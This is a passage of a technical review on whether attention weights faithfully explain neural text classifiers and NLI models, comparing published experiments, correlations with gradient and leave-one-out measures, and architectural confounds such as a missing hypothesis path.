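Predicted labels were also hard to change. In the hierarchical models, the final attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly due to redundancy, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Removing one of them does not change the label, even though that sentence was a good reason for it.

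To deal with redundancy, they removed items one by one until the predicted label changed. A good importance ranking should put the decisive items first and so require few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with random ranking and with ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in an item's weight would affect the probability of the predicted label.

The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than the random one to change a model's label, but the gradient ranking generally needed even fewer. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In 10 of these 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. When models applied attention directly to the words of a document, changing the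 label often required removing a large share of the words, especially if the models had recurrent encoders. Models with no encoder required far fewer removals, and for them the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

Serrano and Smith studied only text classification, and they warned that label changes would mean little in translation, where almost any alteration could change the output. Vashishth and colleagues used the JS comparison instead and extended it to text pairs and translation. In single-sequence tasks, they found that ΔJS was generally small even when the two weights differed greatly. In pair-sequence and translation tasks, removing the highest-weighted token changed the output substantially more than removing a random one. They present these results only as plots, without averages.

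Removing a single token probably provides their best evidence about individual tokens, because the proportions among the remaining weights still reflect the second text. But when one token has nearly all the weight, removing it also removes most of the second text's influence on the output.

### Tests that retrain the classifier

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed checking whether a model benefits from attention before using the weights to explain its predictions. They trained classifiers with uniform attention weights on six single-sequence datasets and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. With uniform weights, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. They excluded both datasets from their later tests because "attention is not explanation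 if you don't need it". F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, which they considered borderline, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB.

The losses were larger for hospital discharge summaries. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, a loss of about 9 per cent, and from 0.938 to 0.899 for distinguishing acute from chronic anaemia. Both are single-sequence tasks with a fixed query, and Vashishth and colleagues did not include either dataset. The summaries average about 2,000 tokens, and a plain average over that many vectors probably hides the few words that indicate the diagnosis. The need for selective attention seems to vary with the amount of irrelevant text, even among tasks with only one input.

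Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of each model, differing only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights would vary. The copies produced similar weights on SST but considerably different weights on diabetes summaries without the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights could preserve the output for these summaries is less striking if ordinary retraining also changes the weights substantially.

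Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They imposed the weights from a trained recurrent model (an LSTM) on a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and trained this network to classify the same texts. For comparison, they also trained it with uniform weights, with weights it learned itself, and with weights from an "adversarial" model, which they had trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions while attending to different words. The table shows the F1 scores.

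| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. This is evidence that attention weights in single-sequence tasks are not arbitrary, but it does not establish that the LSTM based its own predictions on the words with high weights. The LSTM also processes the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights may give the simple network some information about the context. For example, the LSTM could recognise that "not good" is negative and put more weight on "not".

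The adversarial models show that models with different attention weights can still make the same predictions. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models that matched the original F1 scores but whose weights differed from the originals by an average JS divergence of more than 0.4. They concluded that attention in these classifiers does not provide a unique faithful explanation. However, they found it much harder to change the weights this way than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search. On every dataset except anaemia, the adversarial weights were also poor guides for the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter left NLI and question answering for future work, so their tests do not compare these results with pair-sequence tasks.

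### The missing hypothesis

The large losses in NLI have a simpler explanation than the loss of selective attention. In the equations that Vashishth and colleagues published, the hypothesis reaches the classifier only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the classifier receives this vector:

$$h_\alpha = \frac{1}{T_1} \sum_{i=1}^{T_1} h^{x}_i$$

*T*₁ is the number of tokens in the premise. The formula does not depend on the hypothesis, so the NLI model receives no information from it, whereas a sentiment classifier with uniform weights still receives information from the whole review. This objection comes from analysing the equations and scores, and Vashishth and colleagues do not discuss it for these models.

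*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from the instructions given to the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". With uniform weights, the classifier receives the same vector for both hypotheses, so it must give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

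The instructions also include a hypothesis that could be true or false given the premise, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The writers had to produce one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so the premise alone gives almost no information about the correct label. A model that never receives the hypothesis should therefore be right about a third of the time, however long it trains.

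With uniform weights in training and inference, accuracy was 33.9 per cent on SNLI and 34.5 per cent on MultiNLI. According to Gururangan and colleagues, always choosing the most common label would give 34.3 per cent on SNLI and about 35 per cent on MultiNLI. Random weights had the same effect because, like uniform weights, they do not depend on the hypothesis. Permuted weights are still computed from the hypothesis but are applied to different tokens, and accuracy was again close to chance.

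The published equations also imply that replacing one hypothesis's attention weights with another's, while keeping the premise the same, would produce exactly the output for the other hypothesis. Changing the weights in this model is therefore equivalent to changing part of the input, so it is very likely to affect the predictions.

### How much the hypothesis accounts for

Gururangan and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much accuracy the model lost by no longer receiving the hypothesis. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI and 53.9 and 52.3 per cent on the two MultiNLI test sets.

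These scores are possible because the writers left clues in their sentences. They often used words such as "nobody" and "no" in contradictions, used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in entailed hypotheses, and added purposes or causes to hypotheses that the premise neither entails nor contradicts. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) later tested RoBERTa, a transformer, on the hypothesis alone and again found good results on SNLI and MultiNLI.

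A model that received the hypothesis but nothing useful from the premise could thus reach about 67 per cent on SNLI. The model with uniform attention reached 33.9 per cent, and this 33-point difference makes up most of the 41.8 points it lost. On MultiNLI, the same calculation accounts for 18 or 19 of the 26.6 points lost. These estimates are rough because the classifiers differ, but they suggest that most of the loss did not come from failing to select the right words in the premise.

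The estimate applies only when the model also trains with uniform weights. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models that had trained on complete MultiNLI pairs but received no premise at test time. BERT scored 35.5 per cent, almost the same as always choosing the most common label. The hypotheses contained the usual clues, but BERT had not learned to classify them without a premise. A large drop in accuracy after a change made only at inference therefore does not prove that the remaining input lacks useful information.

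### A model with a direct path for the hypothesis

The second pair-sequence design that Vashishth and colleagues tested comes from Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*. In the original, the classifier does not rely on the weighted premise alone. It receives the following vector:

$$h^{*} = \tanh(W^{p} r + W^{x} h_N)$$

Here *r* is the weighted sum of the premise's vectors, *h*ₙ is the last hidden vector of the hypothesis, and *W*ᵖ and *W*ˣ are learned parameters. The hypothesis therefore has its own path to the classifier. Its encoder continues from the premise encoder, so *h*ₙ contains some information about both texts.

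Rocktäschel and colleagues reported a score of 82.3 per cent on SNLI for this model and 80.9 per cent for a version without attention, which classified *h*ₙ alone. Uniform weights should lower the original model's score by little more than this difference of 1.4 points, because training could set *W*ᵖ to zero and so remove the effect of the averaged premise.

Vashishth and colleagues, however, report that their version fell from 78.1 to 33.9 per cent with uniform weights. They probably borrowed the encoder and the attention formula but left out the path that gives the classifier the hypothesis directly, since their description doesn't mention one. The loss from uniform weights on SNLI is thus about 44 points without that path and 1.4 points with it, which is close to the 0.8 points that the IMDB classifier lost.

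This is strong evidence that the architecture caused most of the difference between the NLI models and the single-text classifiers. It is not conclusive because neither study trained the original model with uniform weights, and removing attention altogether is a similar but not identical change.

Rocktäschel and colleagues warned readers to interpret the weights in heatmaps with care because the model could also use information that did not pass through attention. When a model has such a direct path, the weights may leave out much of the reasoning. Removing the path makes the output depend heavily on the weights, but this dependence no longer shows whether the weights are selecting words or transmitting the hypothesis.

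The equations that Jain and Wallace published for NLI and question answering also pass only the weighted sum to the classifier. Published equations sometimes simplify the code, so these do not settle how the models worked. For Vashishth and colleagues' models, the near-chance scores support the equations. Vashishth and colleagues also give a similar explanation for one of their results. Permuting the weights that connect the encoder and decoder of a translation transformer caused severe losses in performance, which they attributed to an interruption in "the flow of information from encoder to decoder".

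### Question answering and translation

Question answering has the same problem, since uniform weights prevent the question from reaching the classifier. Accuracy stays above zero because the passage still narrows down the possible answers. On bAbI problems with one supporting statement, the model trained with uniform weights was right 51.7 per cent of the time. If a passage places Mary in the kitchen and John in the garden, a model without access to the question can still pick one of the two rooms and be right half the time. On CNN, accuracy was 32.6 per cent, perhaps because the model similarly picked people or places that the article mentions often.

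In translation, by contrast, uniform weights still leave the decoder with information from both texts. It receives the average of all the source vectors and a record of the words it has produced, but it can no longer focus on different source words at each step. The drops in translation performance are therefore better evidence that the task itself requires selective attention.

With uniform weights in both phases, BLEU fell from 31.3 to 20.9 on Multi30k and from 12.6 to 3.9 on News Commentary. The relative loss was larger on News Commentary, whose sentences are usually longer than Multi30k's image descriptions. This fits the behavior of translation systems before attention, which did worse on long sentences and, like a plain average, gave the decoder the same summary at every step.

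### Needing the weights and explaining with them

Vashishth and colleagues can still defend their interpretation. A heatmap of the weights can explain an output only if the output depends on the weights, as it does in their pair-sequence models. The weights are also worth examining because they are the only place where these models combine the two texts, so anything a model computes about how the texts relate must pass through them.

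A model can depend on its attention weights for a task even if they do not identify the words behind a particular prediction. In an SNLI example from Jain and Wallace, the premise describes a man holding up his bike outside an ice cream shop, and the hypothesis is "a man is running on foot". They found a very different set of weights over the premise that changed the output by only 0.002. The original weights were therefore not the only ones compatible with the prediction, although the model would fail on SNLI as a whole if its weights did not depend on the hypothesis.

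They found a similar case in bAbI, where the question was "Where is Sandra?" and the passage said that John and Sandra had both travelled to the garden. Different weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised by such examples, because the alternative weights had shifted attention to another occurrence of the correct answer. The answer would still be "garden", but a reader of the new heatmap might conclude that the model had relied on the statement about John.

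The weights could also work as a code for information about the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is "The dogs are not outside". The word "not" is a clue to contradiction, but the model has no direct way to pass it to the classifier. The model could learn to put most of the weight on the last word of the premise whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. The classifier could then learn to treat that word's hidden vector as a sign of contradiction, since recurrent vectors can contain information about position. For the premise about the two dogs, the heatmap would highlight "field", even though the model predicted contradiction because of "not" in the hypothesis.

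NLI models seem to use clues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues tested three high-performing models on SNLI. The models scored 92 to 93 per cent on examples that a classifier given only the hypothesis had labelled correctly, and 69 to 73 per cent on the others. A heatmap over the premise cannot show these clues. It is unknown whether the models tested by Vashishth and colleagues use them, but the accuracy of those models would fall sharply under uniform weights in either case.

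### A design that separates the explanations

A better experiment would give the NLI classifier a direct path for the hypothesis and compare learned weights with uniform weights over the premise. Both versions would receive both texts, so any difference in accuracy would come from selecting premise words. Researchers would need to train each version several times, because the difference may be only one or two percentage points.

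The reverse experiment would apply the pair-sequence formula to a single-sequence task. A sentiment model could attend over the first half of each review and use the second half only as the query. The task would still be sentiment classification, but with uniform weights the second half could no longer affect the prediction. A control model that receives only the first half would show how much accuracy to expect without the second. If accuracy with uniform weights fell to the control model's level, the architecture would account for the loss.

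Testing whether the weights identify the right words requires data in which the evidence is known, such as bAbI. Suppose the question is where Mary is, in the example with Mary in the kitchen and John in the garden. If the weights select the evidence, moving weight from "kitchen" to "garden" should change the answer to "garden". Moving the same amount between two irrelevant words should make little difference. If the weights work as a code, the effect of a change should depend on the pattern of the weights and not on the meaning of the words that receive them.

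The classifier in this test should also receive the question directly, so that changing the weights does not change the question. An encoder that processes each word separately would make the results easier to interpret, because the vector for "garden" would contain information only about that word.

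## Agreement with other measures of word importance, and how surveys have read it

Vashishth and colleagues also claim that attention weights in pair-sequence tasks correlate with importance measures. They did not run the obvious check, which is to compare the weights with gradients or leave-one-out scores on both kinds of task. Their only evidence is the test that removes the highest-weighted token and compares the effect with that of removing a random one. Because the weights determine which token is removed, the test cannot show whether an independent method would have chosen the same token. It also does not evaluate how the weights rank the other tokens.

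Jain and Wallace had already published the missing comparison, for single texts and for text pairs.

### Correlations in recurrent models

For every test text, Jain and Wallace calculated Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each of their two importance measures. The table shows the averages for models with bidirectional recurrent encoders, or the range where they gave a separate figure for each label.

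| Dataset | Kind of task | Average tokens | τ with gradients | τ with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | single | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | single | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | single | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Newsgroup posts | single | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | single | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes summaries | single | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 |
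| Anaemia summaries | single | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | pair | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | pair | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two supporting statements | pair | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three supporting statements | pair | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | pair | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 |

If there are no ties, two rankings with a τ of 0.40 put 70 per cent of token pairs in the same order. With a τ of 0.20, they put 60 per cent in the same order.

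The pair-sequence datasets have lower correlations on average than the single-sequence ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were right. Counting each dataset once, the average correlation with gradients is about 0.36 for single texts and 0.26 for pairs. With leave-one-out scores, it is 0.32 for single texts and 0.25 for pairs. The question-answering datasets have lower correlations than every single-sequence dataset except the newsgroup posts, though bAbI problems with three supporting statements are a partial exception. SNLI's correlations are roughly equal to those of the higher-scoring single-sequence datasets.

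Some of the bAbI figures come from inaccurate models. Jain and Wallace's models correctly answered only 48 per cent of the questions with two supporting statements and 62 per cent of those with three, whereas Vashishth and colleagues reported accuracies above 90 per cent. A model that has not learned a task may well have uninformative attention weights. But Jain and Wallace's model for questions with one supporting statement answered every question correctly and still had a correlation of only 0.23. On CNN, the two groups' models were about equally accurate.

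Text length does not explain the pattern either, since the longest texts, the hospital summaries, had some of the highest correlations. Length does affect statistical significance. Correlations were weak for CNN passages and stronger for the much shorter SNLI premises, yet they were significant for 95 to 99 per cent of the passages and only about half of the premises.

Jain and Wallace suggest that attention agrees better with the other measures when a few words reliably indicate a label, as in the tweets and the diabetes summaries. The tweets fit this explanation, since the leave-one-out correlation was 0.40 for those the model classified as mentioning a side effect and 0.29 for the others. For the diabetes summaries, however, the correlation was lower when the model predicted diabetes (0.38) than when it did not (0.44).

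### The exception on SNLI

Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace name SNLI as the only exception when comparing how well gradients and attention match leave-one-out scores. In NLI, then, attention was not clearly worse than gradients as a guide to the effect of deleting a word.

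This is the best support in their results for the correlation claim, but it does not extend to question answering. The SNLI correlation of 0.43 to 0.44 is also about the same as that for the anaemia summaries, where the model classifies a single text with a fixed query. The gap on SNLI may have closed because gradients became a worse guide, rather than because attention improved.

The comparison also covers only the premise, so it takes no account of the clues that Gururangan and colleagues found in the hypotheses.

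The objection that earlier conclusions rested mostly on text classification applies to Serrano and Smith, but less to Jain and Wallace, because five of their twelve datasets contain text pairs. Vashishth and colleagues used the same five in their experiments. They use the gate argument to explain Jain and Wallace's weak correlations for single texts, but do not discuss the equally weak correlations for pairs.

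Jain and Wallace acknowledge a problem with Kendall's τ, which gives every pair of tokens equal importance. Most words in a long text probably have little effect on the output, so their order is close to random, which lowers τ even if two methods agree on the few words that matter. They argue that this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. They accept that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words, and that any threshold for a strong enough correlation is subjective.

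### A direct comparison of the two kinds of task

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, asked whether agreement between attention and other methods depends on the kind of task. They published an expanded version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, in 2022. Their single-sequence datasets were SST and IMDB, without the longest reviews. For pairs, they used SNLI, MultiNLI and a set of Quora question pairs, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. They trained three copies of each model and explained its predictions for 500 test examples per dataset.

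They compared attention with LIME and four other newer methods. One was Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while the input changes gradually from an empty baseline *x*′, here a row of padding tokens, to the real text *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here *f* is the model's output and *x*ᵢ is one number in the embedded text. DeepLIFT also uses a baseline, but compares the activity inside the network for the text and the baseline. The last two methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate Shapley values. These divide the output among the words according to the average effect of adding each word to every possible subset of the others. Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP is based on DeepLIFT.

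Their recurrent model differs from the pair-sequence models of 2019 in an important way. It encodes the two texts separately and applies attention with a fixed query to each. The classifier then receives both weighted sums, *c*₁ and *c*₂, along with their absolute difference and their product:

$$[\,c_1;\; c_2;\; |c_1 - c_2|;\; c_1 \odot c_2\,]$$

This pair-sequence task uses single-sequence attention, so the gate argument applies to both sets of weights. Both texts reach the classifier regardless of the weights' values.

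Neely and colleagues also trained this model with uniform weights. Accuracy fell from 80.7 to 80.4 per cent on SNLI and from 66.7 to 65.9 per cent on MultiNLI. The same change had lowered the accuracy of Vashishth and colleagues' model by 41.8 and 26.6 points. On SNLI, the recurrent model with uniform weights was more accurate than Vashishth and colleagues' model with learned weights (75.7 per cent). This is strong evidence that the earlier losses came from removing the model's access to the hypothesis. It does not show whether attention that uses one text to select words from the other would have improved the recurrent model further.

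The second model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that processes both texts as one sequence. With uniform attention, its accuracy fell by 18 points on MultiNLI, 10 on SNLI and nearly 6 on Quora, but by less than 2 on SST and IMDB. Uniform attention still carries information from both texts to the classifier, so missing text cannot explain this difference. In a transformer, comparing two texts seems to require more selective attention than judging the sentiment of one.

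### Agreement by task

Neely and colleagues found more agreement among all the methods, including attention, on single texts (an average τ of 0.27) than on pairs (0.19). In the recurrent model, the averages were 0.42 and 0.23. These averages combine attention's agreement with the other methods and those methods' agreement with one another, so the apparent reversal of Vashishth and colleagues' claim may not hold for attention itself.

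The table separates them, using averages of the published correlations. It leaves out the comparisons between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP and between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP because the methods in each pair are too closely related. For DistilBERT, the attention scores come from attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the final classification token.

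| Dataset | Kind of task | Recurrent: attention with others | Recurrent: others with one another | DistilBERT: attention with others | DistilBERT: others with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | single | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST | single | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SNLI | pair | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | pair | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Quora | pair | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

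Attention's average agreement with the other methods was similar for single texts and pairs, at 0.18 and 0.19 in the recurrent model and 0.15 and 0.18 in DistilBERT. The differences are in the direction that Vashishth and colleagues predicted, but in the recurrent model, agreement differed much more between SNLI and Quora, both pair-sequence datasets, than between the two kinds of task.

The source of the query made little difference to agreement either. Under Vashishth and colleagues' condition on the two vectors, the weights are interpretable in DistilBERT but not in this recurrent model. If rank correlation measures interpretability, DistilBERT should have the higher agreement, but its average over the five datasets was 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the recurrent model. The test is imperfect because rollout merges many layers of attention into one score per token.

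Agreement among the other methods did change with the task. In the recurrent model, it fell from 0.66 on both sentiment datasets to between 0.22 and 0.36 on sequence pairs. On SNLI, attention agreed with these methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. Jain and Wallace's exception on SNLI fits this pattern. In both studies, attention compares well on SNLI mainly because the measures used to judge it agree less with one another.

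One likely reason is that all five methods give each word a separate score. In a review, "superb" indicates a positive label almost regardless of the other words. In NLI, "guitar" in the premise matters because of "music" in the hypothesis, and methods can divide the credit for the pair differently.

### The case against rank correlation

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to approximate the same values, yet their correlation in DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18. If a low correlation shows that attention is not an explanation, then at least one of these two methods should not count as an explanation either.

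Neely and colleagues also show that similar heatmaps can have almost unrelated rankings. For one SST sentence, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average τ was only 0.01 because the methods ordered the remaining words differently. Comparing only the top few words might avoid this, but there is no obvious number to choose. They cite other work in which explanation methods disagreed widely even on their top features.

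Finally, they object that using one ranking as a standard assumes that a single correct ranking exists. If two words together reveal a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank first.

These arguments are convincing for DistilBERT and for text pairs, where no group of methods agrees well enough to serve as a standard, but they are weaker for recurrent sentiment models. Five methods largely agreed on how to rank all the words in a text for those models, even though LIME works quite differently from the other four, while attention ranked the words differently. Noise from unimportant words cannot explain attention's disagreement, because it would have affected all the methods. The criticism therefore weakens Jain and Wallace's result for single texts less than it weakens any conclusion about pairs, including the claim that attention correlates with word importance in pairs.

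As a replacement, the 2021 version of the study recommends diagnostic tests of the explanation methods. The 2022 version instead suggests trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition, possibly in combination with such tests. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, human intuition can only establish that an explanation is plausible. Neely and colleagues also plan to construct artificial data with a single correct ranking, against which researchers could test faithfulness.

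### Word-level explanations in NLI

In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) compared attention with human highlights from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the words they considered essential to the label. For example, the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and the hypothesis "The kids are frowning" have the label contradiction.

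Their model encodes the two sentences separately with an LSTM. It scores each premise word against the hypothesis's final hidden vector, and each hypothesis word against the premise's. The weights therefore depend on both texts, as Vashishth and colleagues require. The researchers selected every word whose weight exceeded a threshold and compared the selection with the human highlights. They also applied LIME and Anchors to the same model. Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same while other words change.

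Precision is the percentage of selected words that people had highlighted, and the F1 scores are also percentages. Thorne and colleagues reported the precision of selecting every word. The approximate F1 scores in the first row follow from that precision and a recall of 100%, since selecting every word finds all the highlights.

| Method | Premise precision | Premise F1 | Hypothesis precision | Hypothesis F1 |
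|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting every word | 18.5 | 31 | 35.2 | 52 |
| Attention | 20.0 | 19.6 | 46.7 | 39.9 |
| Attention with training penalties | 19.2 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
| Anchors | 42.1 | 27.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 |
| LIME | 60.6 | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.6 |

On the premise, attention was hardly more precise than selecting every word, and it missed about 80 per cent of the highlighted words. Its precision was low partly because e-SNLI has no premise highlights for neutral pairs, so any premise word a method selects in those pairs counts as an error. But LIME was scored the same way and was three times as precise.

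The training penalties encouraged the model to concentrate its weights on some words and give others almost no weight. They raised the F1 score for the hypothesis by 18 points without using the human highlights in training, but the score for the premise barely improved. The researchers chose among versions of the model partly by their scores on the hypothesis, which may have kept the premise score lower.

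These scores measure plausibility, but the comparison with LIME makes the result relevant to faithfulness, because LIME selects words by their effect on the output. LIME and attention had such different precision on the premise that they must often have selected different words from the same sentence. Thorne and colleagues regard this as support for Jain and Wallace. Attention's advantage was speed, at 0.01 seconds per example compared with 64 seconds for LIME.

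They suggest that a good explanation in NLI should compare pairs of words across the two sentences, such as "smiling" and "frowning", rather than score each word separately.

### Attention between pairs of words

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, studied ESIM, a model with attention of this kind that was the basis of many of the best NLI systems at the time. ESIM computes a score for every pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word, so its heatmap is a grid. The score *e*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two words' hidden vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the model uses to find the words in the other sentence that are most relevant to each word.

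They paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses, in which the kid was taking a nap, having fun with her family, or just having fun. The model correctly labelled these as contradiction, neutral and entailment, but the three attention grids looked much alike. The grids showed which words the model had matched, but not how those matches led to the label.

Ghaeini and colleagues therefore also measured the saliency of each score, meaning how strongly a small change in it would affect the score *S*(*y*) of the predicted label *y*:

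$$\text{saliency}_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial e_{ij}}\right|$$

The saliency grids differed clearly. The match between "is playing" and "taking a nap" stood out for the contradiction, and the match between "kid" and "her family" stood out for the neutral pair.

They also compared a small and a large version of ESIM on the hypothesis "A man ordered a book". In one premise John had ordered a book from Amazon, and in the other Mary had. The large model predicted entailment for John and contradiction for Mary, while the small one predicted neutral for both. The attention grids were again similar, but saliency showed that only the large model relied on matching the names with "man".

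Vashishth and colleagues cite this study among those in which attention makes a model interpretable, but Ghaeini and colleagues found that the attention grid alone revealed little about the decision. Their evidence is a few examples, with no correlations, and the three hypotheses about the kid share most of their words, so we should expect similar matches. But the examples show how attention can depend on both texts and still leave out what the rest of the model does with the result. Sun and Lu's polarity scores showed the same limitation for single texts.

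### Testing explanations by deleting words

Researchers can also test an explanation on the model itself, without relying on a second method. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a benchmark for doing this. It contains seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, called a rationale. Models must produce rationales of their own, and two of the scores measure whether these are faithful:

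$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here *m*(*x*)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives its predicted label *j* for the full input *x*, and *r* is the rationale. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that "A man is playing a guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep", and its rationale is "playing" and "asleep". If deleting these words lowers the probability to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.5, which suggests that the words mattered. If the two words alone give a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A low sufficiency value is better because it means the rationale supports the prediction almost as well as the full text.

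These scores can be computed without a correct ranking of every word, but the model has to process texts with missing words. Its prediction can then change because the input is unusual rather than because the missing words were important.

The benchmark could in principle test the claim of Vashishth and colleagues, but only one of its datasets, the film reviews, is a single-sequence task. In the other six, the model must relate a text to something else, such as a question, a claim or a hypothesis. Average text length also ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in a set of medical articles, so a difference between datasets could easily be due to length.

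DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well people agree on the evidence, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for the film reviews and 0.74 for e-SNLI, so annotators agreed about as well on which words to mark in pairs of texts as in reviews. Human rationales may therefore be a workable standard of plausibility for both kinds of task, provided that no one has to rank the words, which Neely and colleagues doubted people could do for pairs.

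### How later work has used the claim

DeYoung and colleagues, who include Jain and Wallace, state that attention weights do not generally provide faithful explanations. They cite Vashishth and colleagues as one of their sources, without mentioning the exception for text pairs. They suspect that the cause is the encoder, which mixes information from different words before the model applies attention. This would affect both single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks.

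Surveys have instead emphasised the exception. In a section on whether attention explains some tasks better than others, Bibal and colleagues repeat the claim that attention weights appear to correlate with importance measures in pair-sequence and generation tasks. They do not test the claim or mention that Vashishth and colleagues did not calculate such correlations.

Bibal and colleagues discuss the most relevant counter-evidence in other parts of the survey. They include the NLI results of Thorne and colleagues among the arguments against attention, and the comparison by Neely and colleagues under evaluation methods, where they mistakenly list question answering among that comparison's tasks. They also describe *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, which reported that permuting the weights had little effect on recurrent models for tasks including NLI and question answering.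 This conflicts with the large effects that Vashishth and colleagues found, but the survey does not compare the two results.

de Santana Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, cover a much wider field, with a critical analysis of 650 works on attention in language, vision and other areas. According to Bibal and colleagues, they cite Vashishth and colleagues for the view that the answer to whether attention is an explanation can depend on the task. Theirs is a review of published work, not an experimental test of that view. Bibal and colleagues mention one further survey, by Ras and colleagues, which notes that the debate has spread to several tasks and that the results are mixed.

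In 2022, Neely and colleagues still cited the paper by Vashishth and colleagues as a preprint, which suggests it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. They cited it, together with Wiegreffe and Pinter, for the narrower point that the case for interpreting attention is stronger when a model needs attention to solve the task. They questioned even this, since a model trained with uniform weights may learn to solve the task in a different way.

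## Studies that change the encoder instead of the task

A rival explanation for the conflicting results is that attention weights can mislead readers when the encoder has mixed information from different words. In a recurrent model, a large weight on "acting" may mainly pass on information about "superb". If so, the weights should explain the output better when the encoder mixes less, in both single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks.

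### An encoder that does not mix words

Jain and Wallace compared their recurrent encoder with a much simpler "averaging" encoder. It passes each word's embedding separately through a single layer, so the hidden vector for "acting" is the same in every sentence. The attention layer works as before.

With the simple encoder, Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.65 to 0.81 on the single-sequence datasets and 0.48 to 0.84 on the pair-sequence datasets. Counting each dataset once, the average was 0.71 for single-sequence tasks, up from 0.36 with the recurrent encoder, and 0.66 for pair-sequence tasks, up from 0.26. Changing the encoder made a much larger difference than changing the kind of task, which shifted the average by about 0.10 with the recurrent encoder and 0.05 with the simple one. The correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was also about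 0.375 higher, on average, with the simple encoder.

Jain and Wallace expected this result, and the attention formulas show why. Suppose someone deletes token *t* from a text. The simple encoder leaves every other hidden vector unchanged, so softmax only has to share out the missing weight in proportion. The weighted sum then changes by:

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(h_\alpha - h_t)$$

A token's effect therefore grows with its weight, unless its vector is close to the weighted sum. This also holds for text pairs, because deleting a word from the premise does not change the query, which comes from the hypothesis. In a recurrent model, the deletion also changes the other hidden vectors, which changes their weights, so the formula no longer applies.

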